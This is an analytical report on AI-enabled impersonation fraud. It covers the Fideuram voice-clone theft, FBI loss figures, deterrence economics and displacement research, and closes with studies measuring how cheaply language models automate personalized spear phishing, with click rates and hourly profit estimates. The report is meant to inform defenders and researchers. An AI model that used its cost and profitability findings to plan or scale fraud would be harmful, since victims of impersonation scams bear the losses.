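# Can defenses deter AI-enabled fraud by cutting its profitability?

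## What is AI-enabled impersonation fraud, and what would deterring it mean?

AI-enabled impersonation fraud uses AI-made text, voice, images or video to help the offender pose as a person or institution the victim trusts, such as a grandchild in trouble, a bank's security desk, a tax official or a company's chief executive. Much of this fraud, from the invented emergency to the laundering of the money, follows patterns far older than AI. But AI lets a fraudster copy a particular person's voice or face and keep up many fluent conversations at once. Banks, telecom firms, police and AI developers have all built defenses, and some of these clearly stop individual frauds. It is harder to tell whether they also make fraud less profitable, so that people attempt less of it.

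A theft from the Italian private bank Fideuram in February 2026 shows how such a fraud works. The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent transfers to complete an international deal. The message hinted that technical problems kept Intesa from making the transfers itself, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows the account in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The fraudsters then phoned, reportedly using the cloned voice of a lawyer whom the chairman knew personally. They sent the account details in emails that looked like the law firm's, and the chairman told the finance department to send about €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon spotted irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries.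 About €53 million came back and some €36 million is still missing, according to the two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Those figures leave €6 million unexplained; il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the recovery at €59 million. Milan prosecutors are investigating one suspect, who is not a Fideuram executive.

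### The five stages of a fraud

The Fideuram thieves had to find a target, contact them, persuade them, get paid and cash out. Any fraud of this type has the same five stages. AI helps much more at some stages than at others, and the defenders differ from stage to stage.

**Finding targets.** The offender needs to know who can send money and whom that person would obey or want to help. At Fideuram, somebody knew that the chairman could initiate large transfers and which lawyer's voice would reassure him. The press accounts do not explain how they knew. A language model can speed up this research by sorting through company websites, social media and leaked records. Interviews, conference talks and company videos also provide recordings for cloning the voice of anyone with a public role, as Il Post points out. Defenses at this stage are limited. A firm can publish less about who approves its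 payments, and companies that hold personal data can guard it better, but a senior lawyer can hardly stop speaking in public.

**Making contact.** Scammers reach prospective victims by call, text, email or messaging app, often from a disguised number or address. AI adds volume and variety. Investment scammers use it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). This variety leaves less to match for a filter that searches for one text sent many times. Telecom firms, email providers and messaging platforms defend at this stage by blocking calls and messages and closing accounts.

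**Persuading.** Fraudsters use the cloned voice or face at this stage. In a 2024 case in Hong Kong that Il Post recounts, an employee received a message about a confidential transaction and grew suspicious. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a fake of the firm's finance chief confirmed the request, and the firm lost $25 million. Fraudsters use such fakes to raise the conversion rate, the share of people contacted who agree to pay. Defenders can run software that detects synthetic audio and video, AI developers can refuse to clone a voice without its owner's consent, and banks can warn their customers. The target can also call the supposed sender back on a number already on file, which requires almost no technology. A call to the real chief executive of Intesa would probably have ended the Fideuram fraud, however good the clone was.

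**Getting paid.** The victim makes the payment. This is authorized payment fraud, which British sources call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and it gets past passwords and security codes because the right person enters them. AI plays a smaller part at this stage, though it may shorten the time available to intervene. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports that traditional wire fraud took two or three days to reach a transfer, while some executive impersonations now get there within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. The timings come from other publications, and a few fast cases do not establish the usual speed. The paper concludes that banks gain more from deliberately slowing risky payments than from slightly better prediction. That is an argument for payment friction, meaning any delay, check, limit or warning between a decision to pay and the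 arrival of the money.

**Cash-out.** The offender has to turn the payment into money that is safe to keep and spend. The payment usually goes first to a mule account, which is a bank or crypto account held in another person's name or a false one, and is then moved on. AI can help forge the documents used to open these accounts. Banks and police can respond by freezing the money. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to hold stolen funds acted in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and got $679 million of it, or 58 percent, frozen. That is a high rate, but the frozen sum equals only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

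### How much of it there is

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 percent of the year's complaints and 4 percent of its $20.9 billion in losses. The FBI had not tracked AI in earlier years, so there is no trend to report yet.

The total also includes fraud that doesn't depend on impersonation. Investment scams account for $632 million of it. Some of these use faked videos of celebrities or executives, while in others AI mainly helps a stranger keep up a conversation with the victim. The categories closest to impersonation are much smaller. Victims reported losing about $30 million to AI-related business email compromise (in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to wire money), $7 million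 to AI-related impersonation of government officials, and $5 million to "distress" calls that mimic a relative. The Fideuram thieves took the equivalent of $108 million, more than three times the American figure for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. When annual totals are this small, a single large theft can outweigh all other change from one year to the next.

The count could be too high or too low. The FBI applies its AI label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which does not show that AI caused the loss. A complaint about a fake trading platform that advertised AI-powered returns would qualify, even if people wrote every message by hand. The label also depends on victims noticing that AI was used. Someone who still believes the voice on the phone was their grandson's has no reason to mention AI, so better voice clones could lower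 the count. The FBI compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in investment fraud overall and concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That is likely true, but the gap would also exist if most investment scammers did not use AI.

Many victims never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this and estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The correction doesn't account for people who report a fraud without knowing that it involved AI, so the true figure for AI-enabled fraud could be far from both the FBI's and the federation's.

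### Blocking, deterring, incapacitating, displacing

A defense can change the amount of fraud in four ways, and it may do several of them at once.

A defense can block an attempt, for example when a bank stops a payment or a telecom firm drops a call. The fraudster then tries somebody else.

A defense can deter fraud, meaning that offenders make fewer attempts because they expect less gain or more punishment. Economists and criminologists have formally modeled how offenders make this decision. Deterrence is attractive because it also protects people the defense never reaches. A gang that gives up stops calling everyone, including the customers of banks with poor controls.

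A defense can reduce attempts by incapacitating offenders, who might still want to commit fraud as much as before but are in jail or have lost their tools.

A defense can instead displace fraud, meaning that offenders switch to other targets, methods, places or crimes when one route gets harder. This helps the defended bank but leaves someone else worse off.

A case in the FBI report shows how a defense can block fraud without deterring it. In March 2025 the FBI's team had a bank freeze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The account's owner, a victim of a different scam, had been instructed to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank warned the sending bank, which issued a recall. This defense helped against both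 frauds but did not deter the second, though whoever targeted the city may not have known about the freeze.

Most public figures on fraud are figures on losses, and losses cannot separate these effects. Suppose that ten gangs work on the customers of one bank. Each gang approaches 100 people a month, and 2 in every 100 lose $5,000, so the customers lose $100,000 a month. The bank then introduces new checks, the police start a campaign at about the same time, and losses fall to $50,000. Here are four ways in which that could have come about:

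| | Gangs still active | People approached at this bank | Share who lose money | Losses at this bank | Added losses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | $100,000 | – |
| Blocking | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $0 |
| Deterrence | 5 | 500 | 2% | $50,000 | $0 |
| Incapacitation | 5 | 500 | 2% | $50,000 | $0 |
| Displacement | 10 | 500 | 2% | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With blocking, the checks catch half the payments and every gang carries on. With deterrence, five gangs decide that the work no longer pays and quit. With incapacitation, the police jail those five. With displacement, all ten keep going but direct half their calls at another bank's customers, so the public's total losses do not change. The bank would report the same success in all four cases. The deterrence and incapacitation rows match in every column, so we can tell them apart only if we know why the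 five gangs stopped. The reason matters because newcomers may replace a jailed gang for as long as the trade still pays.

Losses can even fall while attempts rise. If the checks cut the share of people who lose money to 0.5 percent, and the gangs respond by approaching 2,000 people, the bank's losses are still $50,000. AI makes it easier to approach more people because each extra conversation costs a fraudster little.

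Losses to a type of fraud can fall while complaints about it rise. Between 2024 and 2025, American losses to non-payment and non-delivery fraud, in which a buyer or seller fails to keep their side of a deal, fell by more than a third, from $785 million to $503 million. Over the same period, complaints about it rose from 49,572 to 56,478.

In Britain, losses to authorized payment fraud fell 2 percent in 2024, to just over £450 million, while the number of cases fell 20 percent, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. Jagtiani and colleagues present the declines as a success for systems that interrupt payments before they go through, and they may well be right. But the figures would also fit fraudsters switching to richer victims, or banks catching mainly small payments. The case count also includes only people who paid, so the number of people fraudsters approached could have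 risen or fallen.

Better evidence of deterrence would start with counts of attempted fraud. Telecom firms count blocked calls and banks count refused payments, but those counts rise when filters improve, even if fraudsters don't change their behavior. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the attempts that reach unfiltered decoy phone numbers and email addresses.

The next thing to establish is how many offenders are active, how many have left, and whether new ones have arrived. This is hard even for serious crimes. Besides the Fideuram theft, Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds that used cloned voices, one of about €24 million in May 2026 and one of about €2 million. Il Giornale reports that the prosecutors have not connected the three cases. How much an arrest could achieve depends heavily on whether one gang or three committed them.

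If fraud attempts fall, the prices of criminal services offer indirect evidence of why. If fraudsters are quitting, they need fewer mule accounts, so the price of an account should drop. If banks are closing these accounts faster than recruiters can replace them, the price should rise.

Finally, someone has to add up losses at other banks, through other means of payment such as cryptocurrency, and in other countries. The proceeds of the €24 million theft passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and a gang with that reach can look for its next victim far from Milan.

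## How do models of crime explain the decision to commit fraud?

Economists usually model a criminal as an ordinary decision-maker who compares an offense with the next best use of the same time. Gary Becker developed this model in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Later researchers have mostly extended or disputed the essay. Criminologists have added an account of how offenders choose targets and methods, and research on the economics of cybercrime has added competition between offenders.

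### Becker's model

In Becker's model, a person commits an offense if its expected utility is higher than the utility of doing something else. Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person, and expected utility is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An offense has two outcomes here. With probability p, a court convicts the offender, who keeps the gain Y but suffers a punishment equivalent to losing f in money. Otherwise the offender keeps Y and suffers nothing. So

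EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y includes any enjoyment of the crime as well as the money. For a prison sentence, f is the sum of the earnings and freedom that the offender loses.

Raising either p or f lowers the expected utility of fraud, which can deter someone who was nearly indifferent but not someone who finds fraud far better than any alternative. Adding up everyone's decisions gives what Becker calls the supply of offenses, O = O(p, f, u), where O is the number of offenses and falls as p or f rises. The term u covers all other influences, including legal income and people's willingness to break the law. In Becker's model, people can turn to crime without having unusual motives, because "their benefits and costs differ" from other people's.

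On paper, p and f can substitute for each other. Take an offender who is risk neutral, which means caring only about the average amount of money. Then U(x) = x, and the equation reduces to

EU = Y − p × f

Only the product of p and f matters. A 4 percent chance of a punishment worth $50,000 costs the offender $2,000 on average, and so does a 0.2 percent chance of a punishment worth $1 million. But the second policy is cheaper for the state, because it needs fewer detectives, prosecutors and judges. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the state does best by pushing p close to zero and making f very large. One obstacle he notes is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme.

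The substitution is no longer one for one if offenders care about risk itself. Raising p by 1 percent reduces expected utility in proportion to U(Y) − U(Y − f), the whole difference between getting away with it and not. Raising f by 1 percent reduces it in proportion to f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar to someone already being punished. The first effect is larger when

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

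For people who like risk, each extra dollar is worth more than the last, so a small chance of ruin deters them less than a larger chance of a moderate loss, even when the average loss is the same. Judges had long believed that making punishment more likely deters crime more than making it more severe. Becker concluded that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

But offenders could show the same pattern because they give less weight to the future. Suppose an offender gives each year of a sentence a fifth less weight than the year before. A five-year sentence then counts as 3.4 years at full weight, and a ten-year sentence as 4.5. Doubling the sentence from five to ten years adds only a third to the expected punishment, while doubling the chance of conviction doubles it.

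### Is certainty more effective than severity?

The evidence suggests that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In *Deterrence* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of both. Studies of police presence consistently find that adding police, or deploying them differently, deters crime. Studies of making long prison sentences longer find a modest effect at most. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a review of two decades of economics research, Chalfin and McCrary call the evidence for deterrence mixed overall. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences.

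Police have a fairly large effect on crime. Using data on medium and large American cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated an elasticity of about −0.5, so 10 percent more police would reduce the total cost of crime by about 5 percent. The effect was stronger for violent crime than for property crime. An estimate like this can't separate deterrence from the effect of taking offenders off the street.

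The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published a re-analysis of experimental and quasi-experimental studies of drunk-driving laws, a mass suspension of sentences in Italy, and young people reaching the age at which they face adult punishment. Most of the studies suggested that the prospect of prison deters little crime at current sentence lengths. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively suggest moving money from imprisonment to policing.

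In a later chapter also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows the claim to the certainty of apprehension. This matters for cross-border fraud. Becker's p is the product of the probabilities that police identify the offender, that they can make an arrest, and that a court then convicts. Investigators may get better at identifying suspects without raising p much if the suspects live in a country that will not arrest them.

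It is unclear how far these results apply to fraud, because they come largely from street crime. A burglar can see a patrol car, but someone making calls from another continent learns about enforcement from news and gossip. However, Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* reports an argument that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so when the perceived chance of detection is very low, even a small increase could have a large effect. An arrest that other fraudsters hear about might then deter more than its effect on p would justify. The same article notes that repeat offenders already bear the stigma of being known as criminals, which is another reason they might respond more to the chance of arrest than to the sentence.

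### Making the crime itself harder

If punishment is unlikely, a defender can still reduce Y. For a fraudster, Y is the chance that the fraud works times the money they can keep, minus the cost of trying. The criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed an approach suited to this, the rational choice perspective, in *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986). It assumes that offenders make roughly sensible decisions with little time and poor information. It also separates the decision to become involved in a type of crime from the decision to attack a particular target. A fraudster who chose fraud years ago may still hang up on a target who asks too many questions.

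Clarke's situational crime prevention targets the second decision. In its basic form, the defender makes a crime harder, riskier to carry out, or less rewarding. Requiring staff to call an executive back on a known number makes an impersonation harder to complete. Holding a large transfer overnight gives someone time to notice the fraud. Limiting transfers to new payees reduces how much one successful fraud can bring in. Defenders can use all three measures without identifying the offender or going to court.

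Defenses also penalize fraudsters sooner and more predictably than a prison sentence does. A fraudster who loses an afternoon on a failed attempt feels the loss that same day, every time, while prison is a remote possibility. So even if a call-back rule hurts fraudsters less on average than the threat of prison, they may respond to it more.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, reports that new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, and that researchers found no sign that the offenders had switched to any of several plausible alternative crimes. The guide argues that very easy opportunities encourage crime, and that people who offended only because it was easy may stop when the opportunity is removed.

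### What happens when anyone can join

Becker's offender takes the gain from a crime as given, but that gain depends on how many other people commit the same crime. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies this idea to phishing, in which criminals send messages that imitate a bank or website to steal passwords. It borrows its model from the economics of fishing, where nobody owns the sea and boats keep arriving until an extra one earns no more than its crew could earn ashore.

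In the model, phishers put in a total effort E, which we can measure in hours. Their combined takings are H(E), and an hour costs them a. Most of that cost is the money they could have earned doing something else. As long as average takings per hour, H(E)/E, exceed a, newcomers join and existing phishers work more. Entry stops when

H(E) / E = a

At that point, the free-entry equilibrium, phishing's total revenue equals its total cost, and the average phisher earns no more than in the next best job. Becker had hinted at this result in a footnote, observing that if the fraud industry is competitive, the value of offenders' time, capital and risk should roughly equal what victims lose.

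Herley and Florêncio also argue that total takings fall as effort rises, because money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next, and victims become more careful after losing money. Suppose, for example, that when there are n fraudsters, each takes $(100 − n) a day, and that anyone can join them. Everyone could otherwise earn $20 a day legally, except in the row with lower legal pay.

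| | Fraudsters | Daily takings of each | Total daily takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gang controls the trade and hires people at $20 a day | 40 | $60 | $2,400 |
| Free entry, legal pay $20 | 80 | $20 | $1,600 |
| Free entry, legal pay $10 | 90 | $10 | $900 |
| Free entry, legal pay $20, and a defense halves takings | 60 | $20 | $1,200 |

The last row matters most for deterrence. The defense at first cuts each fraudster's takings from $20 to $10, which is less than legal work pays, so people start leaving. They stop when 60 remain, because those 60 compete less with each other and earn $20 again. The number of fraudsters falls by a quarter without anyone being jailed. Total losses also fall by only a quarter, although the defense takes away half of what each fraudster would otherwise have got. A survey of fraudsters' earnings before the defense and after people had left would find no change.

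In reality, people's alternatives differ, so a cut in takings should first drive out the marginal offenders, who barely preferred fraud to their next option, while those with the worst alternatives stay. Herley and Florêncio argue that technology has the same effect when it makes phishing cheaper, because people in low-wage places can afford to work for less and drive out the others. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return.

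Herley and Florêncio estimated that 0.37 percent of 165 million American web users typed a password into a phishing site each year. They assumed that half of these people had their accounts compromised and that each lost $200, the median loss in a 2007 survey, for a total of $61 million a year. That is about $540 a year for each of the 113,000 participants another study had counted in an online market for stolen data.

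This is only a rough check. The two figures cover different groups, since the takings are American and the market's participants need not be phishers. The choice of the median matters even more. The usual method is to multiply the number of victims by the mean loss, which was $886 in the same survey, for a total of about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio had reason to distrust the mean, because a few extreme answers can distort it. In one survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, including one person's doubtful claim to have lost $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. But some victims do lose very large sums, and the median doesn't reflect the size of their losses.

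The prediction that fraudsters' earnings fall to the level of other jobs depends only on free entry. The prediction that their total takings shrink also depends on fraud depleting the pool of victims, which may not happen. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, mentions that people who have already fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for an offer to recover their money. That would make the pool more profitable for the next fraudster. However, people who get too many scam calls may stop answering unknown numbers, which hurts every fraudster, as well as hospitals and schools that need to reach them.

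Some kinds of fraud may also be hard to enter. A passable phishing email takes little skill, but a theft like the one from Fideuram takes careful research and a way to launder millions. If few groups can do both, competition will not quickly bring their profits down, just as it doesn't for the single gang in the table. According to an essay that Schneier (2012) quotes in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*, a few offenders do well, but most face a "relentless, low-profit struggle". A defense that makes the majority quit could still leave the skilled minority making good profits.

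### Why scammers drive most people away

Labor is a large cost in fraud that depends on conversation. Herley (2012) used this cost to explain why so many scam emails are absurd. On one website that collected scam emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned another West African country, even though the "Nigerian scam" was already a standing joke. Scammers who can invent a dead banker and a secret fortune could surely also name a less suspicious country.

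According to Herley, absurd scam emails save the scammer work. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that may last weeks. Most people who reply to a plausible email will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd email gets fewer replies, but from people who are much more likely to pay. The scammer loses some potential victims but still makes more profit.

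The arithmetic is simple. Let d be the share of people who would pay if the scammer worked on them, G the net gain from each of those, and C the cost of working on someone who doesn't pay. Working on everybody makes a profit only if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, or equivalently if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1 in 100 people would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise, the scammer needs a way to choose whom to pursue, which the email provides.

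Choosing whom to target gets much harder as potential victims become rarer. Herley considers an attacker who, shown one person who would pay and one who would not, can tell which is which 90 percent of the time. Each success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If 10 percent of people would pay, the attacker makes the most money by going after about a quarter of the population, and gets money from 8.2 percent of the population. If only 1 percent would pay, the attacker should go after 1.6 percent of the population, and gets money from 0.34 percent. A tenfold fall in potential victims cuts actual victims by a factor of 24, because many of the remaining potential victims are no longer worth finding.

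So a defense could also protect people it doesn't reach. If warnings or payment checks make most of a population unprofitable to approach, a fraudster may give up on the whole population. Herley proposes creating the same effect by giving scammers many plausible targets who will never pay. Volunteers called scam-baiters already do this by hand, mostly for fun.

Luck also matters for small operators. In another of Herley's examples, a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of a failure, and the attacker chooses targets to maximize average profit. The attacker still has a 37 percent chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts. At $20 per attempt, that is a loss of $20,000, and the attacker cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck or a bad plan. Some offenders will run out of money and quit a fraud that is profitable on average.

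Herley's argument depends on C being well above zero. If software can hold the conversation, a scammer has less reason to screen out people who are unlikely to fall for the scam, and we should expect more believable messages sent to more people. Herley also treats the risk of arrest for internet attackers as negligible, which removes p and f from the decision. That may be a fair approximation for someone sending emails from a safe country, but it leaves the police no role except raising attackers' costs.

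### When offenders go elsewhere

Higher costs and lower takings don't reduce crime much if offenders can switch to other targets. To measure this switching, called displacement, researchers commonly count crimes before and after a new measure in three places: the protected area, a nearby area where offenders might go, and a similar area too far away to be affected. The distant area shows what would probably have happened without the measure. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 110 in the nearby area, and don't change in the distant one. Then displacement has offset a quarter of the drop of 40 in the protected area, and the measure has still prevented 30 crimes overall. If crimes in the nearby area fall too, the measure has also helped there, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

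Guerette and Bowers (2017), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, first published in 2009, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention. Many of these looked for more than one kind of displacement, making over 570 checks in total. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks and signs of diffusion in 27 percent. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the size of the effects. In these, when crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved. *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type. The fraud examples below are only illustrations.

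| Type | What it could mean in fraud | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Calling people in another country | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | Moving from fraud to extortion | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Calling another bank's customers | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Asking for cryptocurrency instead of a bank transfer | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Calling on weekends, when fewer bank staff are at work | 31 | 36% | 16% |

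Displacement may be a minor problem for neighborhood burglary, but this review, which people often cite to show that it is minor in general, is less reassuring about fraud. The high rate of diffusion comes from the spatial checks, where it was more common than displacement. In the remaining 300 checks, researchers saw displacement in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. These figures are more relevant to fraud because fraudsters who meet an obstacle at one bank would mostly change targets or tactics.

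They are also only counts, so a small shift adds as much to them as a large one. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the reviewers recorded whether results were "consistent with" displacement, which is a weak test. Its guide adds that researchers can miss displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Some of these evaluations might have counted a thief who switched from stealing cars to defrauding people online as a success. Another systematic review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, looked at measures covering areas larger than a crime hot spot and again found that displacement was uncommon, but studying larger areas doesn't help detect offenders who have moved online.

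According to the guide, offenders who want money are more likely to look for another source of it than those acting out of anger, and career criminals are more likely to adapt than opportunists. People prefer places and methods they know, so most displacement happens close to the original crime. A fraudster's familiar ground is more likely to be a language and a script than the few streets a burglar knows. Someone who poses as one bank's security desk can pose as another's with hardly any practice. Moving to a country with a different language has been harder, but AI translation could make it easier.

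### Visible and hidden defenses

Whether a precaution shifts crime onto other people depends partly on whether offenders can see it. A thief who sees a steering-wheel lock can take the next car instead, so the number of thefts may stay the same. If thieves cannot tell which cars are protected, they have to consider the risk with every car.

The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt tested this in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), a study of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thieves can't tell from the outside whether a car has one. LoJack became available in different American cities at different times, so Ayres and Levitt could compare changes in car theft between them. Car theft fell sharply where LoJack was available, and other crimes did not change appreciably, so there was no sign that car thieves had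 switched to other crimes. In high-crime areas, they estimated the benefit to society of one more LoJack at about fifteen times its cost. The person who paid for it got less than a tenth of the benefit.

That last result suggests that people will buy too little hidden protection if left to themselves. Banks are in a similar position. A bank that quietly traces stolen payments and helps police find mule accounts makes fraud less profitable against everyone, including its competitors' customers. If it instead makes its own payments conspicuously slow, fraudsters will go to its competitors, so it may keep most of the benefit and its own loss figures will look better than if it had traced payments.

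Fraudsters can detect a hidden defense more easily than car thieves can detect LoJack. A car thief may never learn which car led to the arrest, but fraudsters can cheaply make many attempts against a bank and will soon notice that its payments fail more often. A hidden defense therefore stays hidden only if it acts rarely, varies, or takes effect long after the payment. If offenders can still tell which banks are protected, the alternative is for every bank to adopt the same defense, so that offenders can't switch to a less protected one.

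### Where the models fit poorly

In Becker's approach, offenders respond to the risk they perceive, but the state controls only the actual risk, and some fraudsters don't know their own odds. The approach doesn't assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly. Tyler (2024) summarizes research on deterrence and finds that people's estimates of risk often, though not always, affect how much they break rules. A police operation that triples the actual chance of arrest may deter nobody if nobody hears about it. Publicizing a few arrests could deter more people, at least until offenders notice that their friends haven't been arrested.

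Mistakes about how much fraud pays are just as important. Herley and Florêncio suggest that stories of easy riches keep drawing in newcomers who overestimate the earnings from phishing. Each may quit after a few bad months, but others take their place, so the trade can continue indefinitely even if the average participant is worse off for it. They compare it to a gold rush, in which each prospector hopes for the best outcome though most get the average one. More experienced criminals may do better by selling tools to the newcomers than by using them. In such a trade, cutting earnings would deter people slowly, and only as they heard that fraud paid less. Police and journalists who exaggerate criminals' profits would also be helping to recruit newcomers.

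The models fit workers in scam compounds even less well. In these guarded sites, many of them in Southeast Asia, criminal groups hold people and force them to defraud strangers. Someone who faces a beating for refusing isn't comparing fraud with a legal job, and the threat of prison will do little to deter them. The model applies better to the operator, who can close the compound, move it or switch the workers to a different scam. Forced labor can be cheaper than hired labor, even after the cost of guards, food and bribes, so a compound may survive a fall in revenue that would put a gang of willing workers out of business. Attempts might even rise at first if the operator responds to lower revenue by making everyone work longer hours.

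Finally, many people who join willingly have no legal job that pays nearly as well. The model can represent this as a low value for the alternative to fraud, which means defenders would have to cut takings very far before such a person preferred to quit. Prison also deters them less in one respect, because Becker counts lost legal earnings as part of its cost, and they have few to lose. Better legal work would raise both the value of quitting and the cost of prison, and Chalfin and McCrary's review found good evidence that crime responds to it. However, banks and telecom firms can do little about wages abroad, so they need to know how far takings must fall, which depends on the costs of each type of fraud.

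### What the models predict

The models make several predictions that evidence on fraud could contradict:

- Longer sentences should change attempts very little where arrest is unlikely. Arrests should change them more, but only among offenders who hear about the arrests and think that they could be next.
- If police remove some fraudsters and the trade still pays as well as before, newcomers should replace them. Attempts would fall and then recover. A lasting fall would suggest that the police had also raised costs, frightened others, or removed people whose skills were hard to replace.
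- A defense that cuts takings should make some offenders quit even without arrests, starting with those who have the best alternatives. The earnings of those who remain may recover, so the number of active offenders is a better measure than their income.
- Visible protection at one bank should lead to more attempts against similar customers at other banks. Protection that offenders can't see, or that every bank adopts, should reduce attempts more widely, although some offenders may still change their methods.
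- If conversation becomes cheaper, fraudsters should screen people less and approach many whom they used to ignore. If it becomes more expensive, they should concentrate on the likeliest or richest targets, and the number of attempts could fall much faster than losses.

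## How has AI changed what a fraud costs and earns?

AI has made it far cheaper to research a target and write to them, and it can now handle much of the conversation. Forging an identity also appears to have become cheap. There is little sign so far that AI has cut the cost of laundering the proceeds. AI's effect on earnings is much less certain. The figure police and journalists quote most is that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable, but it comes from a comparison that cannot show this.

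### Researching people and writing to them

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to the recipient, which requires researching the recipient first. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this work AI could take over, using models that are now long out of date. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of phishing email. The AI did its own research online and produced an accurate and useful profile in 88 percent of cases. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, most of it spent on research, while the AI did it for about four cents.

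They then estimated what an hour of each kind of phishing would earn. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, and they subtracted $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, for what the fraudster could make in another job. They had no reliable figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they used three values from legitimate online marketing.

| | Ordinary phishing | Human expert | AI alone | AI with human edits |
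|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who clicked | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Minutes of human work per email | 15 | 30 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Hourly profit if 0.6% of clicks pay | −$5.10 | −$4.60 | $17.90 | $4.50 |
| Hourly profit if 2.35% of clicks pay | −$4.00 | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $36.50 |
| Hourly profit if 7.9% of clicks pay | −$0.60 | $6.10 | $338.60 | $137.90 |

The AI's emails were no more persuasive than the experts', but they were more profitable because each took one minute of human work instead of 30. The paper concludes that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but that figure depends heavily on subtracting a wage from earnings. The human expert makes a profit only in the bottom row, where the AI's profit is about 55 times as large, mainly because the expert earns barely more than the Russian wage. Before the wage is subtracted, the AI earns about 30 times as much per hour.

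Heiding and colleagues also put the cost of building the tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the middle rate, an AI email makes about $1.58, so the fraudster has to email about 10,200 people to recover that cost. The number falls to about 2,900 at the highest rate and rises to about 54,000 at the lowest. An engineer using a current coding model would probably need far fewer hours. But the estimates leave out the work of turning a click into money, so the researchers think all their profit figures are too high.

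The finding that AI tied with human experts is also uncertain. Each group had about 25 people, so one click changed a group's result by four percentage points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same experiment, so it is not newer evidence.

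In a much larger test, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*) emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 3.9 percent of recipients, with no real difference between those written by people and those written by AI. Emails personalized by AI got clicks from 10.0 percent, and emails personalized by hand got 24.2 percent. So AI helped by making personalization cheap, at about three cents an email, or nearer 4.5 cents based on the paper's budget of $150 for 3,310 people. The researchers used only open-weight models on their own computers and the first five search results for each person, so a more determined attacker could expect to do better.

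Emails written by people still get more clicks than those written by AI, but each click costs much more. If a person takes 34 minutes to write a personal email, as in the earlier experiment, and earns the Russian wage, each click costs about $13, compared with 30 to 45 cents with AI.

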